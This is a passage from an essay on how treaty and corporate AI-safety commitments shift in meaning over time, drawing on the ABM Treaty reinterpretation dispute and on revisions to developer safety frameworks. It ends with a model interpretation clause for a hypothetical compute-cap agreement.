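- *The treaty's object and purpose.* If A and B wanted to limit what models can do, it would be odd to ignore more than a third of the computing behind one. That helps B too.

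The reader must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, and any later practice that shows they agree on it. Drafting history comes last. Under Article 32, a reader may use it to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the earlier steps leave the text unclear or produce an absurd result. Drafting history often supports both sides. If an early draft had counted "data generation" and the negotiators had deleted the words, A would have a good argument, but B could reply that they deleted the words because everyone thought them obvious.

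The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reproduces 13 conclusions on later agreements and practice, which the International Law Commission completed in 2018. They are not binding, but a tribunal would probably start from them. Several matter for a training cap:

- An agreed interpretation needs a common understanding that all the parties know about and accept, but it need not be legally binding. A joint press release could be enough.
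- What one party does alone counts only as a supplementary aid, alongside drafting history.
- Silence can amount to acceptance if the circumstances call for a reaction. If A's September report leaves out data generation and B says nothing, B's later protest will be weaker.
- A company's conduct is not practice under the treaty, though it may help a reader assess what the states did. X's run proves nothing about the cap, but A's decision to allow it might.
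- If the parties only agree not to apply the treaty for a while, they have taken no position on its meaning. A and B could waive the cap for one month without weakening it for the other eleven.
- Readers should presume that the parties meant to interpret the treaty, not to amend it.

Practice can still give a text a meaning far from its ordinary one. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's five permanent members for most decisions, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour. But the Council's members have long treated decisions as valid when a permanent member abstains, and the ICJ accepted that practice in 1971.

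A word's meaning can also broaden over time. An 1858 treaty let Costa Rica use a Nicaraguan river for "commerce", and in 2009 the ICJ held that this included carrying tourists. The court reasoned that the parties had chosen a general term for a treaty of unlimited duration, so they must have expected its meaning to evolve. A court would have much less reason to assume that about a 12-month cap. If A and B keep renewing the cap, though, a court might be more willing to read "training" as whatever developers call training by then.

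### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best-known attempt to reinterpret an arms control treaty involved this question of future technology. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a programme to shoot down missiles with lasers and other new weapons, many of them in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted testing and development of such weapons and barred only their deployment. American officials had told Congress for years that the treaty barred testing and development as well.

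Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, shows that the dispute turned on a few short provisions:

| Provision | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars | The treaty covers only systems made of these 1972 components | The components are examples of what such systems contained in 1972 |
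| Article V bans developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers | The ban does not reach new technology | The ban covers every technology |
| In Agreed Statement D, the parties agree to discuss specific limits if someone creates systems based on "other physical principles" | They expected such systems, so development and testing are lawful | They were dealing only with fixed land-based systems, which Article V does not ban |

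The labels are confusing. The "broad" reading gives the two countries broad freedom to test, and the "narrow" one gives them little.

There was a serious textual case for the broad reading. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued that the parties would hardly have discussed possible limits on advanced systems in a separate statement unless they expected to develop them. The drafting history also gave the broad reading some support. Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, wrote in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a secret memo to McFarlane the day after the broadcast, that American negotiators had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviet side had resisted. He called the legal issue "ambiguous".

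John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser in 1972, answered by appealing to the treaty's purpose. The Soviet Union was then strong in existing missile defences, while the United States had the better prospect of inventing new ones. On the broad reading, the Soviet Union had agreed to a permanent ban on the defences it was strong in and left the United States free to develop and test new ones, which Rhinelander thought absurd. Irish finds the text unclear but also favours the narrow reading, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could not work if it covered only old technology.

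Irish also shows that the drafters could easily have prevented the argument. Leading diplomats, lawyers and engineers negotiated for two and a half years and chose the phrase "currently consisting of" for Article II's definition of an ABM system. Defining it as "any current system" would clearly have left new weapons unrestricted, while adding "whether based on current or new physical principles or technologies" would clearly have brought them under Article V.

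By the standards of the 2018 conclusions, McFarlane's announcement could not have changed the treaty's meaning, because both parties must accept an agreed interpretation. Within two weeks, the chief of the Soviet general staff had publicly called the new reading "deliberate deceit". The administration had also announced its conclusion on a Sunday talk show, although the treaty had created a joint commission to deal with questions of interpretation.

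The timing was also odd, since no part of the programme was due to leave the research stage until the early 1990s. Irish suspects that the Defense Department wanted to stop Reagan from reaffirming the narrow reading at his November summit with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

### "Adopted but not applied"

After protests from allies and from the treaty's chief American negotiator, the administration compromised within days. It called the broad reading legally correct but continued to follow the narrow one. Secretary of State George Shultz said the narrow reading still allowed all the tests the United States had planned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*.

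This turned a legal duty into a provisional policy that the president could end at any time. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office had originated the new reading, described the restraint as temporary and accepted that the Soviet Union now had the same right to test. Nitze had also warned that if the United States read its own duties sentence by sentence, the Soviet Union could do the same. That could weaken the American accusation that a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty, because the accusation depended on reading one sentence in the light of the whole treaty.

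### The Senate's response

Congress had more practical power over the dispute than any court. *The Treaty Power* gives an account from the winning side, by Joseph Biden, the future president, who was then a senator, and John Ritch, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. It describes two claims by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. One concerned the facts of the negotiations and of the Senate's debate in 1972. The other was a constitutional claim that a president could reinterpret a treaty without regard to much of what an earlier administration had told the Senate to win its approval.

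Senator Sam Nunn rejected the factual claim in a detailed 1987 study. Sofaer retreated from part of the claim and blamed "young lawyers" on his staff for errors about the 1972 hearings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, he then produced a 300-page report in which he upheld his conclusion and added that the Senate had received a misleading account in 1972. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin attached an amendment to the defence budget that blocked any test that only the broad reading would allow, so they did not need to win the legal argument.

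The Senate addressed the constitutional claim in May 1988, when it approved a different treaty, on intermediate-range missiles. It attached the "Biden Condition" to its consent, which requires the United States to interpret that treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared at the time. That understanding comes first from the text and then from what the administration authoritatively told the Senate. To adopt a different interpretation, a president needs either a statute or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol.

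Reagan objected in a letter (Reagan Library, 1988) that the condition ranked the administration's statements to the Senate above the negotiating record and the parties' later practice, so a treaty could have one meaning under international law and another at home. He had a point, because the Soviets had not heard every statement to an American committee, and a tribunal would not treat those statements as binding on the Soviet Union. But if a president can change a treaty's meaning alone, the legislature's approval counts for much less.

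The United States formally returned to the narrow reading in July 1993. *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud, 1993) quotes a letter in which the acting head of the arms control agency wrote that the treaty banned these systems "without regard to the technology utilized". The Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty with the United States, had already dissolved. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). Withdrawal was a clearer way to get the freedom Reagan's officials had wanted, because everyone knew which duties had ended and when.

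### When a developer edits the text

The Reagan administration needed a legal theory to change the treaty's meaning because it could not rewrite the text. A developer rarely needs one because it can usually rewrite its own commitments. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how much such a text can change in two and a half years.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and set required precautions for each. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to take those precautions. This promise mostly did not depend on what rivals did. The company reserved the right to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state.

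| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Effect of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its precautions fell behind its models | None, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | When it lacked the safeguards required at a capability threshold | It might lower the safeguards if a rival passed the threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When it could not adequately contain the risk and had a "significant lead" | Without such a lead, no duty to delay |

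The exception for rivals grew with each major version until it became part of the main rule. Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval between some routine evaluations from three months to six, a smaller change in the same direction.

Anthropic justified version 3.0 by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that it could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the old pledge with promises to publish regular risk reports and to grade itself publicly against a roadmap of safety goals.

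These difficulties are real, and a company that can no longer keep a promise should say so. Critics answered that the old pledge mattered because it did not depend on competitors. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

The new condition may also rarely apply. Amodei estimates that only a few months separate leading American developers. If that is not a "significant lead", the duty to delay would almost never apply. If it is, Anthropic can end the duty by letting a rival catch up. Anthropic itself decides whether a lead is significant. Nine months after the change, it postponed a training run anyway, so it evidently did not need a duty to make it wait. But anyone who had relied on the 2023 wording could not have insisted on the postponement.

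OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

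Those limits are better than nothing. Still, suppose developers X and Y both adopt such a clause and a third company, Z, releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. X and Y may each lower their safeguards to just above Z's, so that the least careful company sets the standard for all three. The clause also gives Y a reason to describe Z's safeguards as worse than they are.

Rost points out that commitments like these are voluntary because the laboratories designed them that way, and nothing about the models' capabilities requires it. A developer could therefore make the text of its commitments harder to change.

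A developer can keep the words of a commitment but apply them differently, which is harder to notice than an edit to the text. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait covers models that advance the frontier. If the company gradually decides that fewer models do, the wait will cover fewer models, but there will be no new version for outsiders to notice.

### A soft text that hardened

Later practice can also make a text firmer. The White House accord of September 2026 contained no dates, and its companies mostly stated what they believed each of them "should" do. On 3 December representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted four dated steps. The Reuters report, which CNA also carried, quotes parts of the White House's statement and paraphrases the rest, so some of its verbs are official and some are the reporter's:

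| Step | Date | Verb | Whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | Reuters |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | Reuters |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" | White House |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | White House |

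The two official verbs differ in strength. A company that "committed to" having standards by 31 January breaks its word if it has none on 1 February, but one that "will aim to" hold a board meeting can miss the date and say that it tried. It is strange that the weaker verb applies to the meeting, which is far easier to arrange than a set of safety standards.

Other outlets changed how binding the steps sounded when they reported them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* made it sound as if the government had set a date that, according to Reuters, the companies agreed to. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, did the same in the headline but then applied "will aim" to all the measures, although Reuters quotes it only for the board meeting. A reader could think that the companies had received an order, made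 a promise or expressed a hope. Anyone relying on a step should quote the White House's verb for that step and treat "agreed" as a journalist's summary.

Faisal is more careful about the content of the steps. The companies have to hire an auditor by 31 December, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. Announcing a process also doesn't mean the companies have a control that works.

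Even so, the December steps strengthen the accord. The word "compliance" may matter most, because companies cannot review their compliance with a text unless it contains something to comply with. It is now harder for a signatory to claim that the accord only described its beliefs. The rules on later practice do not apply directly to the accord, because it is not a treaty, but an agency or court could reason in much the same way about what the signatories thought they had promised.

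The process could reverse just as easily. If two companies have no auditor on 1 January and neither the White House nor the other four companies object, later readers will reasonably conclude that the dates were aspirations. Somebody should therefore publish a list of which companies met them.

### Choices that limit drift

Defining terms precisely is the easiest way to keep a commitment's meaning from changing later. Following Irish's alternatives, a training cap could define the activity by its function, give examples, and state whether future methods count. A list of current methods alone becomes outdated, as "interceptors, launchers and radars" did.

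The parties can also name an interpreter. The ABM Treaty's joint commission could discuss disputes but could not decide them, and one party could ignore it. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, the three trade ministers could issue interpretations that bound arbitrators. In 2001 they used this power to narrow a vague promise of fair treatment for foreign investors. One tribunal suspected that they had amended the agreement rather than interpreted it. A drafter who creates such a power should therefore state what it cannot change. If the interpreter has to be independent of the parties, the text needs a way to appoint one when they disagree.

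A third option is a rule that the version in force at signing governs. This stops a government from importing a new official definition of "superintelligence" halfway through the term, and it stops a developer from updating a framework that the contract cites. But it preserves any mistakes in the original version. The parties should put the rule in the agreement itself, because if only A's legislature adopts it, as the Senate did in 1988, B will not be bound by it and the parties will again face Reagan's problem of two meanings.

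For a developer, the most useful protection is notice before an amendment. With 60 days' notice, customers can complain, employees can object and a regulator can ask questions.

### An interpretation clause for States A and B

> **Article 13: Interpretation**
> 1. The limit applies to every method of training, including methods that did not exist on the date of signature. Operations used to generate data for a Training Run count towards that run.
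> 2. A reference to another document means the version in force on the date of signature.
> 3. A Party that intends to read a term differently from before shall notify the other in writing at least 30 days before acting on the new reading.
> 4. By 31 March 2027, the Parties shall appoint an Interpreter. If they do not, either Party may ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration to appoint one. If the Parties cannot settle a question of meaning within 30 days of a written notice, either may refer it to the Interpreter, who shall decide within a further 30 days. The decision binds both Parties.
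> 5. Until a question of meaning is settled, each Party shall ensure that no Training Run exceeds the limit on either Party's reading. A Party may raise each question only once.
> 6. The Parties may agree on a meaning only by a written decision in the joint register. Silence, a statement by one Party or the conduct of a developer does not change the meaning of this Agreement.
> 7. Neither the Interpreter nor a decision under paragraph 6 may change the limit or the term.

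Paragraph 1 settles the dispute over X's June run in B's favour, but leaves a smaller one open. If X generated data once and used it to train five models, the Interpreter would have to decide whether the full 5 × 10^26 operations count towards each model.

Under paragraph 5, the party that wants more freedom has to wait, which is the reverse of what happened in 1985. The drawback is that B can delay one of A's runs for about two months by raising an unlikely reading. A might accept this because B can do it only once for each question and A can do the same to B.

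Paragraph 7 separates interpretation from amendment. A and B can still change the limit under Article 8 or extend the term under Article 7, but they must do so openly. They should add Article 13 to the articles that apply provisionally, and keep it in force for any claim that continues under Article 12 after the agreement ends.

Developer X should replace the last sentence of its record clause, under which a change takes effect as soon as X publishes it:

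> If the meaning of this commitment is unclear, X will follow the stricter reading until its independent evaluator publishes a decision. Any change to this commitment, including to this paragraph, takes effect 60 days after X publishes the old and new wording side by side with its reasons. No change applies to a training run that X has already begun.

The words "including to this paragraph" stop X from deleting the notice period and then acting at once, as its earlier pledge allowed. If X now deletes the cap on 1 June 2027 and starts a larger run on 10 June, the old wording still applies, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking it. X would be free to start the run on 31 July.
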